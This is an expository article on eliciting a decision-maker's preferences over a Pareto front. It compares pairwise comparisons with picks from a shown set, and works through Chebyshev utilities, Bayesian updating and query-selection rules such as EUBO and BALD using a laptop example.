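# Eliciting preferences over a Pareto front: pairwise comparisons versus showing the whole front

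## What is there to ask once no option is best on every objective?

Multi-objective optimisation is the part of mathematics and engineering that deals with choices judged on several measures, called objectives. An investor wants high returns and low risk. A drug developer wants a strong effect and mild side effects. Objectives tend to conflict, so past a certain point, improving one means worsening another. A computer can find the options where that point has been reached, but the scores alone don't show which of them a particular person wants. Somebody has to ask that person, whom the literature calls the decision-maker.

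There are two main ways to ask a decision-maker about their preferences. In a pairwise comparison, they see two outcomes and say which they prefer, usually many times. In a front query, they see a whole range of efficient outcomes and pick one.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose we want to maximise every objective, after flipping the sign of any we want to keep low, such as cost or risk. An outcome $y$ dominates another outcome $y'$ if it scores at least as high on every objective ($y_j \ge y'_j$ for all $j$) and strictly higher on at least one ($y_j > y'_j$ for some $j$). The Pareto front is the set of attainable outcomes that no other attainable outcome dominates. From a point on the front, you can gain on one objective only by losing on another.

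Suppose a laptop maker has nine designs, each scored from 0 to 1 on speed and on battery life. The score pairs run (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.8) and so on to (0.9, 0.1). Each step adds 0.1 of speed and takes away 0.1 of battery life, so no design dominates any other and all nine are on the Pareto front. The maker could reject a tenth design at (0.4, 0.5) without asking anyone's preferences, because the design at (0.4, 0.6) is just as fast and lasts longer. But dominance does not rank (0.3, 0.7) against (0.7, 0.3). A student who works in libraries would choose the first and a video editor who never leaves the desk would choose the second, and neither would be wrong.

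Governments faced a grimmer version in the COVID-19 pandemic, an example that comes from Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*. Policy-makers wanted to limit deaths, economic damage and social harm all at once. Sweden imposed fairly light restrictions to spare society disruption, while the Netherlands went as far as lockdowns and a curfew to hold down infections and protect its hospitals. (The two governments may also have disagreed about the forecasts, so the case illustrates the point without quite proving it.)

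Dominance rules out fewer options as the number of objectives grows. If two options get independent random scores on $m$ objectives, the chance that one of them dominates the other is $2 \times (1/2)^m$, which is one in two for two objectives and one in 512 for ten. Quadt and colleagues note that search algorithms that rank options by dominance perform poorly with many objectives because nearly everything they find is on the front.

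### Before, after or during the search

A decision-maker can express preferences before, after or during the search for solutions. In a priori methods, the decision-maker first states what matters and how much, and the computer then solves a single-objective problem. In a posteriori methods, the computer finds a good spread of points on the front, and the decision-maker picks one. Interactive methods show a few candidates, ask questions, use the answers to narrow the search, and repeat. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (Hartikainen and Ojalehto, 2018) also lists methods that ask for no preferences, for cases where no decision-maker is available. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) treats as a separate class pruning methods, which reduce a finished front to a few representative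 points.

Asking for preferences before computing the Pareto front takes little computation, but people find it hard to say what they want before they have seen what is possible. For example, a buyer might ask for a laptop that scores 0.8 on both speed and battery life when no such laptop can be built.

Asking afterwards spares the buyer that guesswork. But producing the front takes time and money, and choosing from a large set takes effort. Ungredda, Marchi and colleagues (2021), in *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, point out that when each option is expensive to test, a small budget covers only a handful of points on a front that may contain thousands. The buyer's favourite probably lies somewhere between the points found, even if all of those are truly on the front.

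Interactive methods concentrate computation on the parts of the front that interest the decision-maker, who learns what is attainable along the way. A drawback is the wait between rounds. Hartikainen and Ojalehto describe a wastewater treatment plant with five objectives where one simulation took about 11 seconds. Each round of questions required some 200 simulations, so the engineer waited more than half an hour after each answer to see the next set of options.

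Pairwise comparisons and choosing from a set of points both date back at least four decades. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, traces interactive methods to the early 1970s. In 1976 Zionts and Wallenius used pairwise judgements to work out a person's weights. In 1983 Steuer and Choo showed people a sample of points from the front, took their favourite, and drew the next sample from a narrower region around it. Pairwise comparisons have been more popular, at least among interactive evolutionary algorithms. Of about twenty that Quadt and colleagues tabulate from 2003 to 2026, about a dozen use pairwise comparisons and five have the decision-maker single out a solution, such as the best, from a set.

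### Turning a preference into a number

To learn from answers, a method needs some idea of what a preference looks like. The usual device is a utility function, a rule that turns an outcome's several scores into one number measuring how much the decision-maker likes it. The rule contains unknown parameters, the preference weights $w$, and the questions serve to find them. A common choice is the Chebyshev utility:

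$$U(y; w) = \min_j \frac{y_j}{w_j}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

One rule divides each of an option's scores by its weight and keeps the smallest result. The weights set how much of each feature the buyer expects, so a laptop's rating depends only on the feature that is worst relative to those expectations. A larger weight on battery life means the buyer needs more battery life to be satisfied.

Suppose a buyer gives speed a weight of 0.3 and battery life a weight of 0.7. The table gives the Chebyshev utility of all nine designs and, for comparison, the weighted sum $0.3 \times \text{speed} + 0.7 \times \text{battery}$.

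| Design (speed, battery) | Speed ÷ 0.3 | Battery ÷ 0.7 | Chebyshev utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.33 | 1.29 | 0.33 | **0.66** |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.67 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 0.58 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 1.33 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 2.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 2.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
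| (0.8, 0.2) | 2.67 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The buyer's best design is (0.3, 0.7), with utility 1, but the weighted sum is highest for (0.1, 0.9), the slowest laptop in the range. Each step down the table trades 0.1 of battery life, worth 0.07, for 0.1 of speed, worth 0.03, so the weighted sum in the last column falls by 0.04 with each row.

Weights are an exchange rate in the weighted sum and a desired proportion in the other formula, so the two can reasonably give different answers for the same weights. The problem with the weighted sum is that no choice of weights can represent a buyer who specifically wants (0.3, 0.7). These nine designs lie on a straight line, so any unequal weights select one end of it, and equal weights tie all nine at 0.5.

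If the front curves inward, towards the origin, no choice of weights gives a point in the hollow the highest weighted sum. Suppose only three designs exist, at (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). None dominates another, so the middle one is on the front. But the average of the two end designs is (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives and so has a higher weighted sum whatever the weights. That sum is the average of the two ends' weighted sums, so at least one end must score at least as high as the average, and therefore higher than the middle design. The same argument works for any point below a line joining two other points on the front. Geometrically, outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and as that line moves inward from far away, it touches a tip of the curve before it reaches the hollow.

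De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, set out the general theorems. Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always yields a point on the front, but every point on the front is guaranteed to be optimal for some set of weights only if the front doesn't bend inward. They looked at structural design, where engineers trade off quantities such as volume, stiffness and peak stress, and found fronts made up of segments of several local fronts, with breaks and inward bends between them. Yang, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, studied machine learning with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one person in its data, but reduces accuracy. The resulting front is S-shaped.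 For nearly all weights, maximising a weighted sum gave one of the front's two endpoints, whereas the Chebyshev optimum moved smoothly along the curve as the weights changed.

For any point $y^*$ on the front with positive scores, some choice of weights gives it the highest Chebyshev utility. If each weight is the point's own score divided by the sum of its scores, every ratio $y^*_j / w_j$ is equal. An option's utility is its smallest ratio, so an option with a higher utility would have to beat $y^*$ on every objective, which is impossible because $y^*$ is on the front. (The laptop scores already sum to 1, which is why the buyer's weights and favourite design are the same pair of numbers.) *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the main reason for building its method on the Chebyshev utility.

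The minimum ignores any surplus, so this buyer would get the same utility from a laptop at (0.35, 0.7) as from one at (0.3, 0.7), although the first is faster and no worse otherwise. A common fix is to add a tiny multiple of the sum of the scores, which is enough to break such ties. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the sharp corner in the formula also causes trouble for optimisers that follow gradients. Nobody has shown that people weigh things this way, but the formula gives a convenient family of preferences, broad enough that any point on the front can be somebody's favourite.

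### Noisy answers, beliefs, guesses and errors

People don't always pick what suits them best. They hurry, or the options are close. A choice model gives the probability that a person with given weights picks each option on show. Yang and colleagues use the most common one:

$$P(\text{pick } y) = \frac{e^{U(y;w)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{U(y_k;w)/T}},$$

where the sum runs over all the options shown. The temperature $T$ sets how noisy the picks are. Near zero, the best option wins almost every time; at a very high temperature the picks are close to random. With $T = 0.2$, the value in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the laptop buyer who sees (0.3, 0.7) next to (0.5, 0.5) picks the first about 81% of the time. Show the same buyer all nine designs and (0.3, 0.7) gets 46% of the picks, with most of the rest going to designs near it.

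Because answers are noisy, a method can't simply rule weights out. Instead, it keeps a posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the answers so far. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each candidate set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a person with those weights would have given those answers. Suppose that the nine weightings from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1) are equally likely before any question, and the buyer then prefers (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3). With $T = 0.2$ again, the total probability of the four weightings that favour battery life rises from 44% to 79%, and that of the true one, (0.3, 0.7), rises from 11% to 21%.

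Often the options' objective values are unknown, as well as the decision-maker's preferences. When each evaluation requires a long simulation or a physical prototype, a method fits a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the objective that is quick to compute. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for any untested option and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. If a laptop took a month to prototype, the maker might build three of the nine and use surrogates for speed and battery life to estimate the other six. The surrogates can then produce a predicted front with little computation, though some points on it may turn out not to be achievable.

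Finally, regret measures how well the elicitation went. It is the utility of the best attainable outcome minus the utility of the recommended one. Ungredda and colleagues call it opportunity cost. If the maker recommends (0.5, 0.5) to our buyer, the regret is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. If it trusts the weighted sum and recommends (0.1, 0.9), the regret is 0.67. The benchmark is the best *attainable* outcome, so regret is measured against (0.3, 0.7) even if the maker never prototypes it. Regret can be zero while the posterior is still vague, because a method only needs to know the weights well enough to choose the right design, so an experiment that reports error in the weights measures something different from one that reports regret.

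### When more is not better

Everything so far assumes that a higher score on any objective is never worse. Ozaki and colleagues state this as a condition on the utility function, which should never fall as a score rises. Without this assumption, discarding dominated options could remove the one the person prefers. Many quantities violate it, such as room temperature, which nobody wants as high or as low as possible.

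Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, tested whether filtering by dominance can discard the option that people would have preferred. They constructed six small problems, each with two measured quantities, here called A and B, and one or two people with preferences over them. A preference function gives each person's liking for every level of a quantity. It may rise or fall steadily, or peak at a target value. The goal is to find the option with the highest overall preference, which is a weighted sum of these likings.

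Dominance filtering requires someone to declare whether more or less of each quantity is better. Özer and Wolfert tested the filter leniently, trying all four combinations and counting it as successful if the preferred option lay on any of the four resulting fronts. In two of the problems, the attainable outcomes form a rectangle, and each front is a single corner. In the other four, they form a filled circle, and the fronts together make up the whole rim.

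| Problem | Attainable outcomes | Preferences | Preferred option lies | Filter keeps it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rectangle | One person: less A, more B | At a corner | Yes |
| 2 | Rectangle | One person: less A, a target for B | On an edge | No |
| 3 | Circle | One person: less A, a target for B | On the rim | Yes |
| 4 | Circle | One person: a target for each | Inside | No |
| 5 | Circle | Two people: opposed on A (straight-line preferences), same target for B | On the rim | Yes |
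| 6 | Circle | Two people: opposed on A (curved preferences), same target for B | Inside | No |

The filter kept the preferred option in three problems and removed it in three. Problem 2 is the simplest failure. The person wants as little A as possible and a middling amount of B, so their favourite option is partway along the left edge of the rectangle. Whichever direction we declare better for each objective, some corner dominates that option, and the person likes all four corners less.

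Problem 6 is the more unsettling case. The two people disagree about A, but each of them has a perfectly steady preference, one for more and the other for less. Only the shape of those preferences differs from Problem 5. One person's gains taper off as A rises while the other's losses speed up, and when the two are added together the total peaks somewhere in the middle. A group can end up with a target that none of its members has. (Both of them do want a target value of B, so the problem isn't free of targets to begin with.)

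Özer and Wolfert state that three misses out of six constructed problems don't show how often this happens in practice. The result does disprove a guarantee, as they claim. Their own method maximises the overall preference across every attainable outcome, so it gets all six right by construction, and the comparison isn't really a test of rival methods.

Their conclusion that Pareto filtering should not come before preferences seems too strong, however. The filter fails because it works on the raw quantities. Suppose the objectives for Problem 2 were instead how much the person likes the level of A and how much they like the level of B. More of each is then better by definition. The overall preference is a weighted sum of these likings with positive weights, so its maximum is always on the front, by the first of the theorems above. With objectives defined this way, the front would keep the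 preferred option in all six problems. But somebody must know about the target before the search starts, and a purely a posteriori method never collects that preference information.

Anyone eliciting preferences would find the damage hard to spot. An option the filter has discarded appears in no pair and on no displayed front, so the decision-maker would go on giving sensible answers about the remaining options.

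## How does a method learn preferences from pairwise comparisons?

In a pairwise comparison, the decision-maker chooses between two options instead of scoring them. Leenders, Quadt and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *DT-PBO* why this is easier. Someone who rates a slice of cake 7 can't easily say why it isn't an 8, but they know whether they prefer chocolate cake to carrot cake. One such answer reveals little, so a method has to combine the answers to several comparisons.

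### The loop

Most methods start with a prior over the preference weights. They then repeatedly show the user two outcomes, record which one the user prefers, and update the posterior with Bayes' rule. The posterior guides the choice of the next pair. After the last question, the method recommends the design with the highest expected utility. A design's expected utility is its average utility over the candidate sets of weights, with each set counted in proportion to its posterior probability.

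The update needs a choice model. With only two options on show, the formula for picking from a set reduces to the logistic likelihood:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{U(A) - U(B)}{T}\right)}.$$

The choice probability depends only on the difference in utility. If the two options are equally good, the person picks each half the time. They pick $A$ 73% of the time if its utility is higher by $T$, and 95% of the time if it is higher by $3T$. Many papers instead use the probit model, which adds normally distributed noise to each option's utility and produces a very similar S-shaped curve.

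The laptop buyer has true weights of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on battery life, with $T = 0.2$. They have already preferred (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3), which left the three weightings that most favour battery life with a probability of about 20% each. The maker now shows them (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8), and they pick (0.4, 0.6).

To update, we work out how likely a buyer with each candidate weighting would be to give that answer. A buyer with weights (0.4, 0.6) would give the two laptops utilities of 1 and 0.5. The difference is $2.5T$, so this buyer would pick the laptop at (0.4, 0.6) 92.4% of the time. This weighting had a probability of 17.3% before the answer, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.173 × 0.924 = 0.160. The same products for all nine weightings add up to 0.585, so the new probability is 0.160 / 0.585, or 27%.

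| Weights (speed, battery) | After 1st answer | Chance of giving 2nd answer | After 2nd answer | After 3rd answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 20% | 25% | 8% | 13% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 21% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| **(0.3, 0.7)** | 21% | 72% | 26% | 43% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 17% | 92% | 27% | 22% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 11% | 88% | 17% | 4% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 5% | 84% | 7% | 2% |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1% | 81% | 2% | 1% |
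| (0.8, 0.2) | 2% | 78% | 2% | 1% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 2% | 75% | 3% | 1% |

If the maker stopped after two answers, it would recommend (0.4, 0.6), which has an expected utility of 0.82, and the buyer's regret would be 0.14. Instead, it asks once more, showing (0.3, 0.7) next to (0.5, 0.5), and the buyer picks the first. Now (0.3, 0.7) has the highest expected utility, 0.85 against 0.83 for (0.4, 0.6), and the recommendation is right, although the posterior probability of the true weights is still only 43%.

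This went smoothly because the buyer picked the better laptop on all three questions. With this much noise, that would happen only about 55% of the time.

### An early version without probabilities

Zionts and Wallenius's 1976 method assumed that a person's preferences followed a weighted sum of the objectives, and it had no choice model. The computer maximised the sum for some trial weights, asked the person to judge trade-offs around the result, and turned each judgement into an inequality that the true weights $w$ had to satisfy. If the person preferred $A$ to $B$, then $w \cdot A > w \cdot B$, which ruled out some of the possible weights. The computer then picked new weights from those that remained and repeated the process until the person wanted no further changes.

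This method would fail after two answers from the laptop buyer. Preferring (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3) implies that battery life has the larger weight, but preferring (0.4, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.8) implies that speed does. No weights satisfy both inequalities, even though both answers accurately reflect the buyer's preferences.

A choice model would solve only part of this problem. The method could recover from a mistaken answer, because the answer would lower the probability of the true weights instead of eliminating them. But if the buyer's preferences don't follow a weighted sum, a probabilistic update will treat their sensible answers as noise.

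### A few weights or a flexible surface

Later methods differ most in how much they assume about the shape of the utility function. One approach fixes the formula and learns a few parameters. Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*, give the example of a cancer patient choosing a treatment. A slow computer simulation predicts each treatment's effectiveness, side effects and cost, and the patient compares pairs of predicted results. Their framework accepts any family of utility functions with a known formula, and they note the weighted sum is the most widely used.

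Their main objection to earlier work was that it found the single utility function that best fitted the answers and then optimised as if that function were correct. If a patient's answers fit several quite different utility functions, optimising for one of them could produce a treatment that the patient dislikes. So the method keeps the whole posterior over utility functions and simulates the treatment with the highest expected improvement over the best one simulated so far, averaging over plausible preferences and outcomes. (This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses surrogate models to choose the next test when only a limited number can be run.) The comparisons guide this search, and at the end the patient sees the Pareto front of the simulated treatments and picks one.

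Astudillo and Frazier's experiments assumed error-free answers, so one wrong answer could rule out the correct preferences, as with the 1976 inequalities. Ozaki and colleagues allow for mistakes with a probit model. For the Chebyshev weights, they start from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for positive numbers that sum to 1. The posterior has no simple formula, so the method samples many plausible weights from it. The user can answer questions while the expensive tests continue, and each new test uses the answers received so far.

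A method that assumes a fixed utility formula has few parameters to learn. A Chebyshev utility has one free parameter for two objectives and four for five objectives. But the method can't learn a preference that the formula can't express, however many comparisons the user makes.

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, model the utility function as a Gaussian process instead of assuming a formula for it. This assumes little more than that similar outcomes have similar utilities, so the model can represent a preference for a material that is neither too stiff nor too flexible, or for a drug concentration near a target. A Chebyshev utility can't represent these preferences because it never falls as a score rises.

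A Gaussian process needs more answers than a formula does. With a formula, an answer about light laptops also helps predict preferences among heavy ones, while with a Gaussian process it mostly helps with similar laptops. Lin and colleagues' main experiment used 75 comparisons, in three sessions of 25. Their model also has to learn from the comparisons whether more of an objective is better. As a compromise, Ozaki and colleagues use a Gaussian process with the added information that utility never decreases when an objective improves.

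### Choosing the next pair

The simplest rule is to pick two outcomes at random. Astudillo and Frazier did this in their experiments, drawing from the designs already tested. Random questions take no computation, but many waste the decision-maker's time, because the laptop maker already knows what the buyer will probably say about a very slow laptop.

A second rule is Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, which looks for a question that the plausible weights answer differently. It scores a pair by the information gain:

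$$\text{BALD}(A, B) = H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H[\text{answer} \mid w]\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if we knew the weights. Two nearly identical laptops score close to zero because the buyer's answer would be a coin toss under every weighting, so we would learn nothing about the weights from it. The pair (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8) scores higher. After the first answer, the overall chance that the buyer picks (0.4, 0.6) is 59%, which is also close to a coin toss, but the two weightings that lean most towards battery life put it below 25%, and all the others put it above 70%.

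The knowledge gradient asks what an answer is worth to the recommendation. Some uncertainty about the weights is harmless, because the same design would be best either way. The rule therefore computes how much the expected utility of the recommended design should rise after the answer:

$$V(A, B) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)].$$

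After the buyer's first answer, the best recommendation has an expected utility of 0.787. The maker could next ask the buyer to compare (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). The expected utility of the best recommendation would rise to 0.824 if the buyer picked the first and to 0.844 if the buyer picked the second. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the expected gain is 0.045, compared with 0.036 for repeating the first question.

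This calculation is easy for nine laptops but slow when the outcomes form a continuous range, because every possible answer to every possible question requires a new search for the best recommendation. Lin and colleagues proposed a faster rule, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO). It picks the pair with the highest value of $\mathbb{E}[\max\{U(A), U(B)\}]$, the expected utility of the person's favourite of the two. They proved that when answers contain no errors, any pair that is best by this measure is also best by the knowledge gradient.

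For any question, let $A'$ and $B'$ be the designs that the method would recommend after each of the two answers. Asking the person to choose directly between $A'$ and $B'$ is at least as good as asking the original question, because they get the one they like more instead of the one the method infers they prefer. So the best question shows two designs that might each be the final recommendation.

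Of the 36 possible pairs of laptops, EUBO ranks the pair (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8) highest after the buyer's first answer, and the pair (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5) highest after the second, which is why the example used them. But EUBO ignores noise. If the buyer made no errors, the first of those questions would be worth 0.096, about twice its real value. Lin and colleagues also proved that the loss from ignoring noise is limited. If $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each option's utility, the pair EUBO picks is worth at least as much as the best error-free question minus 0.43$\lambda$.

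A method must also decide which outcomes to show. Because the questions are about preferences, the decision-maker can compare hypothetical outcomes that haven't been tested. Lin and colleagues tried pairs from anywhere in a box between the lowest and highest value of each objective. They also tried pairs from one plausible version of the attainable set, drawn at random from the surrogate model for each question. The box includes outcomes that can't be attained, such as a laptop that scores 0.9 on both speed and battery life, and knowing how much the buyer would like that laptop doesn't make it possible to build.

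Lin and colleagues tested these rules with simulated decision-makers who picked the worse option 10% of the time. The main problems had three to nine objectives and included vehicle safety and car cab design. EUBO with plausible outcomes did at least as well as every other rule on all of them. BALD with plausible outcomes came close behind, and EUBO over the whole box did worse because it kept exploring outcomes that no design could reach. In the full loop of questions and tests, only a search that already knew the true utility function beat EUBO. A method that learned utility directly from the design settings, ignoring the measured objectives, did not match EUBO. So the set of pairs a rule can choose from seems to matter about as much as the rule itself.

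### Looking ahead exactly

Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, showed that the shortcut isn't needed for pairs. The difficulty had been that after an answer, the utility no longer follows a normal distribution, even if it did before. Wu and Gardner observed that learning "$A$ beat $B$" is the same as learning that $f(A) - f(B)$ plus some normal noise is positive, where $f$ is the unknown utility. Statisticians already have a formula for the average of one normal variable given that another, related one is positive. With the noise variance set to 1, it gives the new expected utility of any design $x$:

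$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A \succ B] = \mu(x) + \frac{\phi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)} \cdot \frac{\text{Cov}[f(x), f(A) - f(B)]}{s}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\mu(A) - \mu(B)}{s},$$

where $s = \sqrt{\text{Var}[f(A) - f(B)] + 1}$, $\mu$ is the expected utility before the answer, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A design's expected utility rises if it resembles the winner more than the loser. The fraction $\phi(\tau)/\Phi(\tau)$ is large when $\tau$ is very negative, so an upset moves the estimates much more than an expected win.

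The experiments used six standard test functions with two to seven design variables and 100 chosen questions after an initial batch, with results averaged over 20 runs. Simulated answers about the best 1% of designs were wrong 10% of the time in one setting and 30% in the other. With the lower noise, the exact rule beat random questions, EUBO and a standard rule from ordinary Bayesian optimisation on all but one function. The standard rule was competitive with EUBO, although it was not designed for comparisons.

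Looking ahead exactly helps only if the assumed noise is about right, as Wu and Gardner's own tests show. On a two-variable function with error-free answers, EUBO ended with a slightly smaller regret than the exact rule, 0.0182 against 0.0191. The exact rule still assumed noisy answers, so it avoided comparing designs that were close together, while EUBO compared near neighbours around the peak. The rule is also exact only for the single step ahead, because the model of the answers so far is still an approximation. The tests had one hidden utility function over designs and no separate objectives, so they don't show how much the rule would gain on a Pareto front.

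### A person with more than one set of weights

All these methods assume that a person's answers come from one utility function. Suppose our buyer works in a library on weekdays and edits video at weekends. On Monday they prefer (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3), and on Saturday the reverse. A single-utility model treats one of the answers as a mistake and recommends the compromise, (0.5, 0.5).

Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, instead assume several archetypes, each with its own Chebyshev weights and its own share of the answers. The model infers the weights, the shares and the number of archetypes, up to a set maximum. The questions serve both to identify which archetype is answering and to refine that archetype's weights. The method uses information gain to score each pair for both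 purposes, then combines the scores.

They tested it on two standard problems with six and eight objectives, and on 10,000 simulated designs for a plastics plant with seven objectives. For the plant, they simulated three types of stakeholder, with economic, environmental and health priorities. Dubey and colleagues report a regret of 0.282, against 0.697 for Ozaki and colleagues' method, though they don't say which problem these figures come from. Regret fell faster than with the single-utility methods on all three problems.

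The simulated people switched between archetypes, which the new model assumes and the older one rules out, so the new model's advantage was to be expected. When Dubey and colleagues simulated people with a single archetype, a single-utility method did best, with the mixture close behind. They list tests with human decision-makers as a next step, so how often real people switch between archetypes is still an open question.

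Knowing the archetypes also doesn't determine which design to recommend. Dubey and colleagues look for the design with the highest utility averaged across archetypes. For a buyer split evenly between weights of (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3), every laptop from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3) has the same average, 0.71. The average therefore can't pick one of them, and it might be more useful to learn that this buyer needs two laptops.

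### Answers as a decision tree

A decision-maker can't easily see why a Gaussian process recommends a design. Leenders and colleagues replace it with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules such as "is speed below 0.45?". Each rule splits the outcomes in two, and the computer chooses the split that best separates winners from losers. To score a split, it ignores pairs whose outcomes fall on the same side. For the remaining pairs, it subtracts the number of winners on one side from the number on the other, then divides the size of the result by the number of comparisons.

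The laptop buyer's three answers are enough to grow a small tree. The winners had speeds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the losers had speeds of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5. Splitting at 0.45 separates two winners from their faster losers and leaves the other pair together, so it scores 2/3, the highest of any split on speed. A second split at 0.3 separates the remaining pair. The tree ranks the middle group, with speeds from 0.3 up to 0.45, above the slow and fast groups. The middle group contains the buyer's favourite and (0.4, 0.6), and the tree ranks these two equally until the maker asks about them.

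Leenders and colleagues compared the tree with two Gaussian-process methods on eight test functions, using 20 initial and 200 chosen comparisons. The tree did better on three moderately or very bumpy functions and clearly worse than the stronger Gaussian-process method on two smooth ones. It ran 10 to 400 times faster. They also converted real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi into answers to comparison questions. Both the tree and the Gaussian process found a person's favourite in fewer than nine questions about 70% of the time.

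Quadt and colleagues put the same tree inside NSGA, a widely used evolutionary algorithm that improves a population of designs at once and tries to spread them along the front. Their version asks questions in four rounds and steers the population towards the group that the tree ranks first. They ran it with 50 simulated decision-makers on problems with two to five objectives, asking between 8 and 20 questions. For each final population, they measured how far the designs fell short of what the simulated decision-maker wanted (the loss), both on average and for the best design. The table compares each method with plain NSGA, which asks no questions, so negative values are improvements.

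| Method | Average loss, 4 objectives | Best design's loss, 4 objectives | Average loss, 5 objectives | Best design's loss, 5 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadt and colleagues' tree | −41% | +7% | −34% | +22% |
| Gaussian process | −48% | +76% | −53% | +109% |
| Older decision-tree method | −43% | +131% | −43% | +184% |

Asking questions improved the population as a whole, but plain NSGA had the best single design. A method that narrows its search to a promising region misses the ideal design if the region is slightly off. The new tree narrowed its search less than its rivals did, and its best design suffered less. The measure overstates plain NSGA's advantage because it is based on only the best design in the final population, which the decision-maker would still have to find among 96 designs with four objectives or 128 with five.

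The trees are readable, but readers can misinterpret them. In a car-design example where lighter is better, the tree favored cars that weighed *at least* 1,676 kg. The simulated person didn't want a heavy car, but allowing more weight made it possible to reduce the force of a crash or the damage to the cabin. The tree showed this side effect as if it were a preference.

### When the search leaves the front

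A learned utility function is an estimate, and unless the model forces the function to increase with every objective, it can rate a dominated outcome above one that dominates it. A search guided by that estimate can then settle on a design the decision-maker would reject after seeing the alternative.

This can happen even with a correct utility function, because the Chebyshev utility ignores any surplus and can give a dominated design the same score as a better one. The search also tests whichever design looks best under uncertain predictions, so a neighbouring design may still be better on every objective.

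*User-Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality* (Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) adds a repair stage to Lin and colleagues' loop. The method, PUB-MOBO, asks a question chosen by EUBO, tests a promising design, and then moves from that design towards the front. It uses the surrogate model to estimate, for each objective, the direction in which small changes to the design would improve that objective fastest. It then looks for a weighted average of these directions that improves all the objectives at once, and takes a small step that way. It stops when the best average is close to zero, because the objectives then conflict and the design is probably near the front. This stage needs no input from the decision-maker, and the method never has to map the rest of the front.

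The climb depends on how accurate the estimated directions are, so after each step PUB-MOBO tests the new design and then one more point nearby to improve the estimate. A climb has up to ten steps, so it can use up to 20 tests.

Ip and colleagues compared four versions on six problems with two to four objectives, using a budget of 100 tests and 20 repetitions. The loop without climbing was among the worst on every problem. Climbing on predictions alone was about as bad, because poor estimates often ended the climb early. Testing each step helped on the three artificial problems but not on the three engineering ones. The full method, with the extra test at each step, did best on every problem in both regret and distance from the front. It also needed fewer tests and questions to reach that result, even counting the tests spent on climbing.

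Ip and colleagues gave their simulated users a utility function that always scores a dominating outcome higher, so these users wanted every step towards the front. A person with a target for one of the objectives would sometimes want to stop before reaching the front.

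## How much can one answer tell, from a pair and from a larger set?

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it can yield at most one bit, however well a method chooses the pair. A pick from $q$ options can yield at most $\log_2 q$ bits, which is 2 bits for four options and 3.17 for nine.

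The limit follows from the definition of information gain. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, write the gain in two equivalent ways:

$$H[w] - \mathbb{E}\big[H[w \mid \text{answer}]\big] = H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H[\text{answer} \mid w]\big].$$

The left side is the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. The right side is the BALD score, which involves only uncertainty about the answer and is much easier to compute. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) uses the same identity to construct an informative pair directly, without scoring every candidate. The expected drop is at most $\log_2 q$, because the first term on the right cannot exceed that and the second, which is subtracted, is never negative. A question reaches this limit only if all the answers are equally likely beforehand and the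 weights fully determine the person's answer.

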